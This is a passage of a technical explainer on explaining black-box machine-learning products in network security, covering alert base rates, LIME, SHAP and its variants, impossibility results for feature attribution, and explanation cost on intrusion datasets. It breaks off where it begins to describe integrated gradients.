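# Explainable AI for Black-Box Products on Computer Networks: Methods, Limits and Public Funding

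## What "black box" means for AI products on a network

Explainable AI is the set of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced an output. It is needed when a model is a black box, meaning that the people who depend on the model cannot tell why it produced an output because it is too complex, its maker keeps it secret, or both.

Many of the products that guard or run computer networks contain such models. They sort traffic, files and log entries faster than any staff could and pass anything suspicious to a security operations centre, the team that investigates security alerts and decides how to respond. These centres typically have four tiers of analysts, according to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), and the Tier 1 analysts, who are often junior, look at alerts first. They can see that a model has flagged a machine but may have no way to see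 why.

### The products

The intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic and raises alerts on suspected attacks, is among the oldest of these products. *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021) dates the first ones to 1980 and distinguishes two designs. Misuse-based detection compares traffic with past attacks. It is fast and raises few false alarms, but offers little protection against new attacks. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it. In principle this catches new attacks, but it raises many false alarms, and the profile goes out of date when habits change, as many businesses found when millions of employees began working from home in 2020. Machine learning can be used in both designs. In misuse-based detection, a model learns the signs of an attack from labelled examples, so nobody has to write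 the rules by hand.

Malware detectors examine files. Early ones matched each file against lists of known byte sequences, and attackers responded with malware that alters its own code as it spreads. Musser and Garriott cite some estimates that up to 94 percent of malicious executables in 2018 had traits of this kind. Machine learning suits this problem because a model can detect features that many variants share. Other anomaly detectors analyze security logs or track a single user's habits. Logs have been scanned for anomalies since the 1990s, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

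Other products process alerts that have already been raised. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe models that filter out likely false alarms, rank the remaining alerts and combine related ones into one account of an attack. Assistants built on language models then summarise the incident, draft a response plan or answer an analyst's questions. In traffic-control products, a model forecasts congestion, then chooses routes or slows some connections. Its mistakes slow or break services, and the network's engineers have to find out why.

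*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes machine learning as now common practice in intrusion detection. It is less clear how well the alert-ranking layer works outside the laboratory. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues had evidence from production or the field.

### From packets to an alert

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department starts to contact other machines on the office network. Its messages travel as packets, small blocks of data whose headers record their source and destination. A sensor groups packets that share the same two addresses, two port numbers (which mark the service at each end) and protocol. Each group is called a flow and is roughly one conversation between two machines.

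Software then turns the flows into features, which are measured properties of the input, such as the number of connections a device opens in a minute. Say the laptop opened 212 connections in the last minute, 94 percent of them got no answer, and the average flow had three packets. The model takes these numbers, probably with several dozen others, and returns a score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is above the 0.90 threshold that the vendor or the buyer set, so the product raises an alert with the laptop's address, the time, a severity level and a label such as "unusual internal connections".

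Each step discards information. About 600 packets became a few dozen features, the features became one score, and the score became a label. A worm looking for machines to infect could produce these numbers, but so could an inventory tool that the IT department installed the day before. A score of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97 percent chance of an attack unless someone has checked the scores against confirmed outcomes.

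### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, is usually a black box of the first kind. Even its maker, who can print out every parameter, may be unable to say why it gave the laptop a score of 0.97.

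Secrecy is a different obstacle, and it can hide something simple. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors and that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. A company that charges for each prediction has little reason to offer those rules. Security vendors also have a more respectable motive for secrecy, because an attacker who knows exactly what a detector measures has a better chance of avoiding it.

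Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A contract or a law can end secrecy, but it can't make a large neural network understandable. The options there are to use an explanation method or to replace the network with a simpler model.

Using a simpler model may reduce accuracy less than people assume. Rudin argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful, structured features, and the features of a network flow seem to fit that description. Musser and Garriott cite a 2018 review of several dozen experimental results, in which deep learning was not reliably more accurate at misuse-based detection than decades-old methods. This only partly supports Rudin's argument, because the older methods include random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and nobody can read several hundred trees at once. Rudin's experience comes from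 criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, so her claim still needs testing on network traffic.

### Who can inspect what

How much of a black box a person can inspect depends on who that person is. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out a scale of access for outside auditors of AI systems. The lowest level is query access, termed "black-box access" in the paper, which lets auditors design inputs and study the outputs. The highest is internal access to the model's parameters and to its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or in a parameter would change the output. Alongside this scale, the paper includes knowledge of how the developer made the system, such as its training data, code and documentation. For network products, the scale needs another level below query access.

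| | Can inspect | Cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineer | Parameters, gradients, code, training data, threshold | What the customer's analysts found after an alert, unless they share it |
| Buyer with query access | The output for any traffic or file the buyer submits, and how it shifts when the input changes | Parameters, gradients, training data, the part of the product that produced the output |
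| Buyer who sees only alerts | The alerts, the fields the vendor put in them, the buyer's own logs | The output for a changed input, the scores of traffic that raised no alert |

A buyer who sees only a product's alerts learns nothing from it about the attacks it missed. The buyer also cannot test how the product would have responded if the laptop had opened 50 connections instead of 212, and most explanation methods depend on such tests.

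Query access is much better, though opinions differ on how much an audit can establish with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and shows how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues stress its limits. An auditor cannot test every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of, and rare failures are hard to find. The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. This matters on a network, where one product may combine several models with hand-written rules and a buyer cannot tell which of them flagged the laptop. The two positions are compatible, since query access can be necessary but not sufficient. A network detector that keeps updating its picture of normal traffic may also score the same flow differently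 on Monday and on Friday, so repeated queries do not all test the same model.

Internal access removes most of these limits but does not reduce complexity, so even the vendor's engineer, who can see everything, may need an explanation.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks make up a tiny share of traffic, and that alone can make most alerts false, even with a very good detector. Take 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of the malicious flows raises 99 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,900 flows, it adds about 1,000 false ones. The analysts receive about 1,099 alerts, and only 9 percent of them are real. As a conditional probability:

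P(malicious | alert) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

Catching more attacks would hardly increase the share of alerts that are real. Even with a perfect catch rate, only 100 of 1,100 alerts would be real, or 9 percent. For about half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.01 percent of harmless flows.

Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formally stating this problem, the base-rate fallacy, and consider it a primary driver of alert fatigue two decades later. They also cite one large operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, or one in 10,000, compared with one in 11 in the example above. This is only one site, but it suggests that the example overstates the share of alerts that are linked to true attacks.

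If we assume an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, 1,099 alerts take about 183 hours, or 23 eight-hour shifts. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts coping with such loads by using blanket rules to suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity score that the tool supplies. All of these leave gaps that a capable attacker can use.

Attaching a reason to each alert would not change the arithmetic, but it might reduce the time it takes to dismiss a false alert. For example, an analyst who reads that unanswered connections were the main reason for the laptop's score, and who knows that the new inventory tool ran at noon, can close the alert in a minute. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help analysts work faster or better.

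### What the expert wants to know

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the classic account of this difficulty, examines why machine learning was so little used in real intrusion detection. An anomaly detector reports that some activity differs from past activity, but the operator needs to know what the activity means, which the anomaly score doesn't show. Sommer and Paxson called this a semantic gap. It arises partly because the meaning depends on the site. File sharing between laptops may be routine at a university but a breach of policy at a bank, even when the traffic is identical.

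Because of this gap, the analyst with the laptop alert still needs to know whether the alert is real, what to do about it, whether the model is using sensible evidence, and when the model will fail.

An account of the model can help an analyst judge whether the alert is real, but it cannot settle the question, because the deciding fact, such as the inventory tool, may not be in the data. Rudin describes the same problem in the courts, where COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and many may not know this. Likewise, an analyst who cannot see what went into a score cannot tell whether the model has already considered something the analyst knows. What to do about the alert depends even more on outside facts, such as whether anyone needs the laptop to run tomorrow's payroll. The remaining two questions concern the product more than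 the laptop, and matter most to whoever decides whether to buy the product, tune it or switch it off.

Operators of critical infrastructure ask these questions with more at stake. In June 2024 CSET held a workshop with people from the US government, think tanks, industry, academia and five infrastructure sectors. In their report on the workshop, Crichton and colleagues write that AI systems are hard to test, partly because some "are not fully explainable", meaning that nobody can trace how inputs lead to outputs. They call the lack of explainability "a major deterrent" for operators considering AI. The concern is greatest for customer-facing uses and for operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Many of these operators also work under rules that a system either meets or does not, which are hard to apply to a model whose outputs are probabilities.

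This is informed opinion from a workshop, and the report doesn't count the operators who rejected a product because it lacked an explanation. It also lists other barriers, including a shortage of skilled staff in almost every sector. According to the report, infrastructure providers have used commercial AI products to detect malicious activity for years, so opacity has not kept AI out of network monitoring. It seems to deter operators mainly where a model's error could stop a pump or affect a customer. Participants saw no "magic bullet", but thought continued investment in the research could improve operators' trust.

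### Terms for explanations

A local explanation accounts for one decision. For the laptop, it might be a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the score. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance that it relies on connection counts and hardly ever on the time of day. An analyst with a queue to clear mostly needs local explanations. Someone who wants to know when the product will fail needs a global one, which a set of local explanations does not necessarily provide.

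An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. One example is a short decision tree that raises an alert if a device opens more than 100 connections in a minute and more than half get no answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after the decision to a model that people cannot follow directly. Some of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, while others also use its gradients or other internal values. Authors use the terms differently. Crichton and colleagues reserve "explainability" for post-hoc accounts and "interpretability" for analysis of a model's inner workings, yet when they complain that some systems are not fully explainable, they are referring to inner workings.

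Explanations can also be convincing without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. A second model can match the original's predictions without being a faithful explanation of them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest, most of which use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because age and criminal history both correlate with race in her data, a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone. Anyone who took that second model for an explanation would believe that the original used race.

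On a network, faithful and plausible explanations differ most when a model has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task. Suppose the developers recorded all their attack traffic from one laboratory machine. A model could score very well in tests by learning that machine's address, and then miss the same attack from anywhere else. A faithful explanation would point to the address, and an expert would see at once that something was wrong. If the explanation were merely plausible, it would mention scanning and unanswered connections, and the expert would have no reason to look further. Flaws in method are common enough to make shortcuts a real worry. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten pitfalls that are widespread in security research, even in papers at top conferences.

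## Scoring the evidence behind one alert with LIME and SHAP

An analyst who wants to know why the accounts laptop scored 0.97 will most likely get a feature attribution. In network security, most attributions come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) or SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model, while SHAP divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory. Both work on almost any model, which helps to explain their popularity. Both also depend on altered copies of the input, which is a weakness because these copies often describe traffic that no network could produce.

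### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one input. The method has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, by switching off randomly chosen parts of it or changing their values.
2. Submit each copy to the model and record the score.
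3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a handful of features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, G is the set of simple models to choose from, L measures how badly a simple model g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues use

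L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a list of which parts remain, D is the distance from the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. In practice Ω is just a limit of K features. Finding the best K exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

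LIME needs only query access to the model f, not access to its internals. A buyer who sees only alerts cannot query the model and so cannot use LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The test score did not reveal this shortcut. An attack detector takes the same kind of shortcut when it learns the address of the laboratory's attack machine.

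The neighbourhood width σ can change whether a feature looks important. For example, with everything else about the laptop fixed, the model might give 0.10 to any device that opens fewer than 100 connections a minute and 0.97 to any device that opens 100 or more. The laptop opened 212. In a narrow neighbourhood, all the copies with meaningful weight have between about 190 and 230 connections and score 0.97, so the best line is flat and LIME gives the connection count a weight of zero. In a neighbourhood wide enough that copies with 12, 112, 212, 312 and 412 connections count equally, the best line rises by 0.17 for every 100 connections, so the connection count looks important.

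For the same model and alert, the narrow answer correctly shows that a few connections more or fewer change nothing, and the wide one that the score depends on the count, but neither shows the jump at 100. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may bend too sharply, even close to the input, for any straight line to represent it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and reporting the result to the user. That check would not help here, since the flat line fits its copies perfectly.

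Chance also affects the explanation, because the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME explanations. An analyst who runs LIME twice on the same alert may therefore get two different lists.

Applications to intrusion detection do not always address these problems. *L-XAIDS* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines LIME with a global ranking of the ten most significant features, using a public dataset of network traffic. Its reported accuracy of 85 percent measures how well the system classifies attacks, not whether the explanations are right.

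### Dividing a score with Shapley values

SHAP treats explaining a score as a problem of fair division. For example, a small detector might use three features: connection rate (A), distinct destinations (B) and time of day (C). It scores the laptop at 0.80. The table gives the expected score when only some of the laptop's features are known.

| Known features | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
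|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With nothing known, the baseline score is 0.10, the average over ordinary traffic. The task is to divide the rise of 0.70 above this baseline among A, B and C.

The rise of 0.70 can be split into parts. Knowing only A adds 0.20, and knowing only B adds 0.10. Knowing both adds 0.70, which is 0.40 more than the sum of their separate effects. C adds nothing, alone or in combination. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule, devised for dividing winnings among cooperating players, splits each part equally among the features that produce it. A gets 0.20 plus half of 0.40, or 0.40. B gets 0.10 plus half of 0.40, or 0.30. C gets 0, and the shares add up to 0.70.

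The general rule follows the same pattern. Let v(S) be the expected score when the set of features S is known, and let d(T) be the piece that belongs to the combination T and to nothing smaller. Then v(S) is the sum of d(T) over every T within S, including the baseline d(∅) = 0.10. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T|, over every combination T that contains i

Revealing the features one at a time gives the same shares. In any given order, the whole of d(T) goes to whichever member of T comes last, and each member comes last equally often. Averaging over all orders therefore splits the piece equally. In the example, A comes before B in three of the six orders and adds 0.20, and comes after B in the other three and adds 0.60, for an average of 0.40. B adds 0.10 before A and 0.50 after it, for an average of 0.30. This version leads to the formula that most papers print:

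φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over every S without i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A, the sum is (1/3)(0.20) + (1/6)(0.60) + (1/6)(0.20) + (1/3)(0.60) = 0.40.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this rule. They considered all explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, including LIME's, and showed that only Shapley's rule has all three of the following properties. The numbers and the baseline add up to the actual score (local accuracy). A feature absent from the input gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall (consistency).

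A list that reads "connection rate 0.40, distinct destinations 0.30" doesn't show that more than half of the rise in the score comes from the two features occurring together. Neither feature alone takes the score above 0.30. This makes sense because a backup job may open hundreds of connections to one server, and only a high rate spread over many machines looks like scanning.

### How SHAP approximates the shares

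Three features make eight combinations. A detector with 39 features, the number in one widely used dataset, has about 550 billion, and no tool can score them all. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples combinations and fits a line to their scores, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination that keeps k of the M features gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

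where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the line to match the baseline and the actual score exactly. With three features, the six combinations in between all get a weight of 1/3, and the fitted line returns 0.40, 0.30 and 0.

LIME's weights have no such guarantee. If its neighbourhood is so narrow that only the original and copies with a single feature switched off count, A's weight is the drop from 0.80 to 0.20, or 0.60, and B's is the drop from 0.80 to 0.30, or 0.50. These weights add up to 1.10, although the score rose by only 0.70. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and in general violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

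Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so Kernel SHAP fills each gap with values from a background sample of traffic and averages the resulting scores. It therefore needs query access to the model and a background sample, which a buyer can record on its own network.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and other colleagues developed later, needs internal access because it reads which feature each branch of a tree tests, the threshold it uses, and the score at each leaf. In return, it is far faster and computes exact Shapley values, given its way of filling in the features left out of a combination. A tree's score depends only on the leaf where an input ends up, and the path to that leaf tests only a few features. TreeSHAP works down each tree once, keeping a running tally of how many combinations of each size reach each branch, so it doesn't have to go through the combinations one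 by one. Its running time grows roughly with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra feature.

For boosted trees, TreeSHAP's contributions normally add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an attack), not probability. A score of 0.97 is a log-odds of about 3.5, so a contribution of 1.0 on this scale is not a change of 100 percentage points in probability.

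### Traffic that cannot occur

Filling gaps from a background sample works well when features vary independently, but network features seldom do. For example, a device cannot reach more distinct destinations in a minute than the number of connections it opens. Suppose the laptop's 212 connections went to 180 machines. To find the score with only B known, SHAP keeps the 180 destinations and takes connection rates from ordinary devices, which may open six connections a minute. The resulting input describes an impossible case, in which a device reached 180 machines with six connections.

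The model was not trained on such traffic, so its training does not determine its response, yet that response affects the attribution. In the table above, the score with only B known was 0.20. Suppose a second model gives the same score as the first to all traffic that can occur, but gives the impossible inputs an average of 0.60. B alone now adds 0.50 and A alone still adds 0.20, which leaves nothing for the combination. The shares become A 0.20 and B 0.50, so the ranking reverses even though the two models agree on all real traffic.

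The marginal version of SHAP borrows values regardless of the known features. The conditional version borrows them only from traffic that matches the known features, so a device with 180 destinations always has at least 180 connections. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional average, but to make the calculation practical they assume that features are independent, which gives the marginal version.

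The conditional version avoids impossible traffic but can credit features that the model does not use. Suppose a detector uses only the connection rate (A), not the number of destinations (B), and gives the laptop 0.80 against a baseline of 0.10. Because 180 destinations imply a high connection rate, the expected score is also 0.80 when only B is known, and it is still 0.80 when both are known. The conditional version therefore gives A and B 0.35 each, although the model does not use B. The marginal version correctly gives A 0.70 and B 0.

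Which error does less harm depends on the purpose. An engineer who suspects that a detector has learned the address of the laboratory's attack machine should prefer the marginal version, because the conditional version would divide the credit between the address and the features correlated with it. The conditional version is more useful to an analyst who wants to know which traffic features accompany a high score, but it is much harder to compute because it requires estimating how dozens of features vary together.

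### HiFi-XAI's remedy

In *HiFi-XAI*, Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to intrusion detection. They call the assumption that features are independent "fundamentally incorrect" for network data, because packet size, protocol and flow duration are highly correlated, and argue that SHAP and LIME therefore misrepresent the model. In their view, studies that apply these standard tools to new detectors have the same problem.

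Their remedy is a conditional version of the Shapley value, which needs only query access to the detector and some training data. For each flow, the method finds similar flows in the training data and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes them as five overlapping bell-shaped clusters. It draws the missing values from that mixture. A language model then turns the most important features into a short text.

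To test the rankings, Awasthi and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the detector's recall on attacks fell, averaged over the attack classes. A larger fall suggests that the method had found features the detector needed. They tested five kinds of detector on two public datasets, CICIDS2017 and CICIoT2023, and report that recall fell most steeply for their own method in every case. On CICIoT2023, removing their method's top 30 of 46 features cut a random forest's recall by 63 percentage points from 96 percent, while removing SHAP's top 30 cut it by 1 point from 97.5 percent. On CICIDS2017, the corresponding falls were 7.4 points for their method and 0.02 points for SHAP.

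The comparison behind these gaps is weaker than it seems. The SHAP figures come from the team's own reconstructions of detectors from other papers, which started from different levels of recall, so the detector differs as well as the explanation method. The published algorithm also does not match the paper's definition. It samples from the mixture without conditioning on the known features, then combines the samples with those features, which is the same kind of mixing that the paper criticises in SHAP. Limiting the mixture to similar flows should make impossible combinations rarer, which may explain some of the improvement. It also changes the baseline, because the method now compares the laptop with devices that behave like it instead of with ordinary traffic.

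Speed is another obstacle. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, the explanation took 125 seconds for CICIDS2017 and 71 seconds for CICIoT2023, although it used under 17 megabytes of memory. At 125 seconds each, the 1,099 alerts from the base-rate example would take about 38 hours to explain.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even when features are independent, readers may draw a conclusion that an attribution doesn't support. If connection rate has an attribution of +0.40, most people would infer that fewer connections would have lowered the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unreliable.

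Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives numbers that add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method for neural networks.

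A model whose only feature is the number of connections illustrates the problem. If it scores 212 connections at 0.80 and the baseline is 0.10, completeness requires an attribution of 0.70, whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as the count moves away from 212. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. They construct models that combine any chosen behaviour near the input with any chosen attribution, by adjusting the model's output far away, where the baseline examples lie. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough to represent such models. Attributions do work for linear models, which lack that flexibility.

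The theorem puts this in terms of a test. Someone uses an attribution to decide between two claims about the model, for instance that its score rises with the connection rate and that it falls. Specificity is how reliably the test keeps the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably it rejects that claim when the second is true. For a complete and linear method, in the worst case,

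specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The same limit applies to finding shortcuts, which means deciding whether the model ignores a feature or responds to it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival, a claim the attributions alone could not support.

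Bilodeau and colleagues' proof concerns a worst case, and they accept that training might produce better-behaved models than the ones in the proof. They respond to this in two ways. First, they show that for a family of very simple curves with randomly drawn shapes, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what the networks did when one feature changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling which way to move a feature and whether the network was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

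SHAP only divides the difference from the baseline among the features, so it can also be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. But this defence gives up one of the main uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues advise querying the model directly. For the laptop, anyone with query access can submit the same input with 50 connections instead of 212 and read the new score. The number of queries grows quickly when several features are changed at once.

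*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that one number per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Bilodeau and colleagues rely on more complex functions. The paper also proposes giving one number to a group of features together. In the examples above, the shares of A and B changed from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.20 and 0.50 when the model responded differently to impossible traffic, but their total stayed at 0.70. An analyst who reads "rate and spread of connections: 0.70" loses little information and avoids an arbitrary split. However, Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups, so it still applies.

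### Whether Shapley values measure relevance

Another objection is to the Shapley value itself. Earlier critics had mostly attacked the tools that approximate it, as Marques-Silva and Huang note in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva calculate the value exactly and still find misleading results.

They judge it by a standard from logic. A set of features guarantees the decision if no change to the other features could alter it, and the set is minimal if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set that guarantees the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples can be read as a detector with four yes-or-no features that raises an alert only if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on. An input with all four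 on therefore raises no alert. Features 1, 2 and 3 guarantee that outcome, because when all three are on there can be no alert, whether or not feature 4 is on. Feature 4 belongs to no minimal set, so it is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is +0.17, the largest in magnitude, while the relevant features get −0.12 each.

Other examples give a relevant feature a Shapley value of exactly zero. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features, and conclude that Shapley values should not be the foundation for feature attribution. They disclose that NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023.

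The Shapley value for feature 4 has a reasonable defense. The example counts all 16 possible inputs as equally likely, and 3 of them raise an alert. All 3 have feature 4 on, so learning that it is on doubles the chance of an alert from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value reflects this change because it measures how far information about a feature moves the expected score, whereas the logical standard tests whether the feature is needed to settle this particular decision. Both are legitimate measures, but it is a mistake to read one as the other. It is also unclear how often they conflict. Huang and Marques-Silva prove lower bounds on the number of functions where they do. These bounds are large in absolute terms, but at most about the square root of the number of possible functions, or 256 out of 65,536 with four features. They call the bounds loose and leave the true frequency to further research.

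Still, the objection matters for an analyst deciding which fact to check first. Someone who wants to overturn the decision about that input would waste time on feature 4, because no change to that feature could reverse it.

### What explanations cost, and how stable they are

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), an August preprint by an independent researcher, measures how much computation TreeSHAP needs on intrusion data. It uses CICIoT2023, which contains traffic from a network of 105 Internet of Things devices and 33 types of attack. Of the dataset's 46.8 million records, 54.8 percent were exact duplicates. A random split would have put copies of the same record in both the training and the test data, so Tolay removed the duplicates, along with identical records that had conflicting labels. That left 20.6 million records with 39 features each.

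Tolay then compared a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees and XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, here 300. All three detected attacks about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.981 and 0.984 on a test set balanced between attacks and harmless traffic, but their explanations differed far more.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
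|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless records wrongly flagged | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to explain 5,000 records | 5.6 s | 700.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Overlap of the top five features after a small change (1 = identical) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The random forest raised the fewest false alarms, but its explanations took 476 times as long as XGBoost's. Tolay does not isolate the cause. Tree depth is a likely reason, because TreeSHAP's running time rises with depth and number of leaves, and the forest's trees could grow to a depth of 20, against 8 for XGBoost. The two models also run on different software, which may contribute to the difference.

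For the stability test, Tolay took 100 records and changed nine continuous measurements, such as packet rate and average size, by amounts scaled to 1 percent of their normal spread. The test counted only changes that left the decision the same and kept the model's confidence within 0.05 of its original value. Most of the top five features stayed in the top five, though for XGBoost the typical change replaced one of them. With all three models, the attributions shifted more for attacks, which analysts most need explained, than for harmless traffic.

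Tolay also tested whether a product could save time by explaining only some decisions. Explaining only alerts cut the work on the balanced test by about 51 percent, but left every missed attack without an explanation, since a missed attack raises no alert. It worked better to also explain records that raised no alert but had an attack score above a low threshold, about 0.0065 for XGBoost. This covered roughly 95 percent of missed attacks and saved 15 to 23 percent of the work. On the unbalanced test set, the saving fell to between 1.7 and 2.6 percent, because nearly 95 percent of those records were attacks.

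Real networks have the opposite mix. In the base-rate example, 1,000,000 flows produced 1,099 alerts. At Tolay's speeds, explaining every flow with the random forest would take about 39 hours, but explaining only the alerts would take two and a half minutes. Computing time is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for anyone who also wants to explain traffic that raised no alert, or who has to run the explainer on a small device. Tolay's timings come from one PC, and the figure for 5,000 records comes from a single run. The "utility" in the paper's subtitle refers to computing time and coverage, and no analysts took part in the study.

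### An attribution describes the model

A feature ranking can describe a model correctly and still reveal very little about attacks, as one of Tolay's checks shows. XGBoost's built-in ranking put most of the weight on a feature named Number, whose median was 10 in harmless traffic and 100 in attacks. Such round figures suggest a quirk in how the dataset's makers recorded the traffic, although Tolay concludes that the evidence neither proves nor disproves a leak. When Tolay removed Number and trained XGBoost again, the F1 score on the unbalanced test changed by 0.00002, so the second model detected the same attacks without the feature the first had relied on heavily.

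The same limit applies to a single alert, because LIME and SHAP use only the features and the model's scores. If a worm and the inventory tool produce identical features, an exact Shapley calculation gives both the same attributions, which can be perfectly faithful to the model in both cases. To find out which one is running, the analyst has to check the laptop or ask the IT department.

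## Explaining neural networks and anomaly detectors

LIME and the general version of SHAP need only query access. When the detector is a neural network, an explanation method can also use its internals. Many intrusion detectors are harder to explain because they judge whole sequences of packets or learn only what normal traffic looks like, so researchers have developed separate explanation methods for them.

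### Gradients and scores that have levelled off

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, so software can work backwards from the score and calculate, in a single pass, how fast the score changes with each feature. This rate is called the gradient for that feature. The simplest form of gradient attribution ranks features by the size of their gradients.

This ranking fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose a detector gives each device a score of min(r/100, 1), where r is the number of connections it opens in a minute. The score rises by 0.01 with each connection up to 100, then stays at 1. At r = 200, adding or removing one connection doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the connection rate appears irrelevant, although it alone determines the score. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, call this the "zero gradient" problem and trace it to flat stretches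 in the functions inside the network. It probably affects explanations of blatant attacks most, because these attacks push the score to its maximum.

Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

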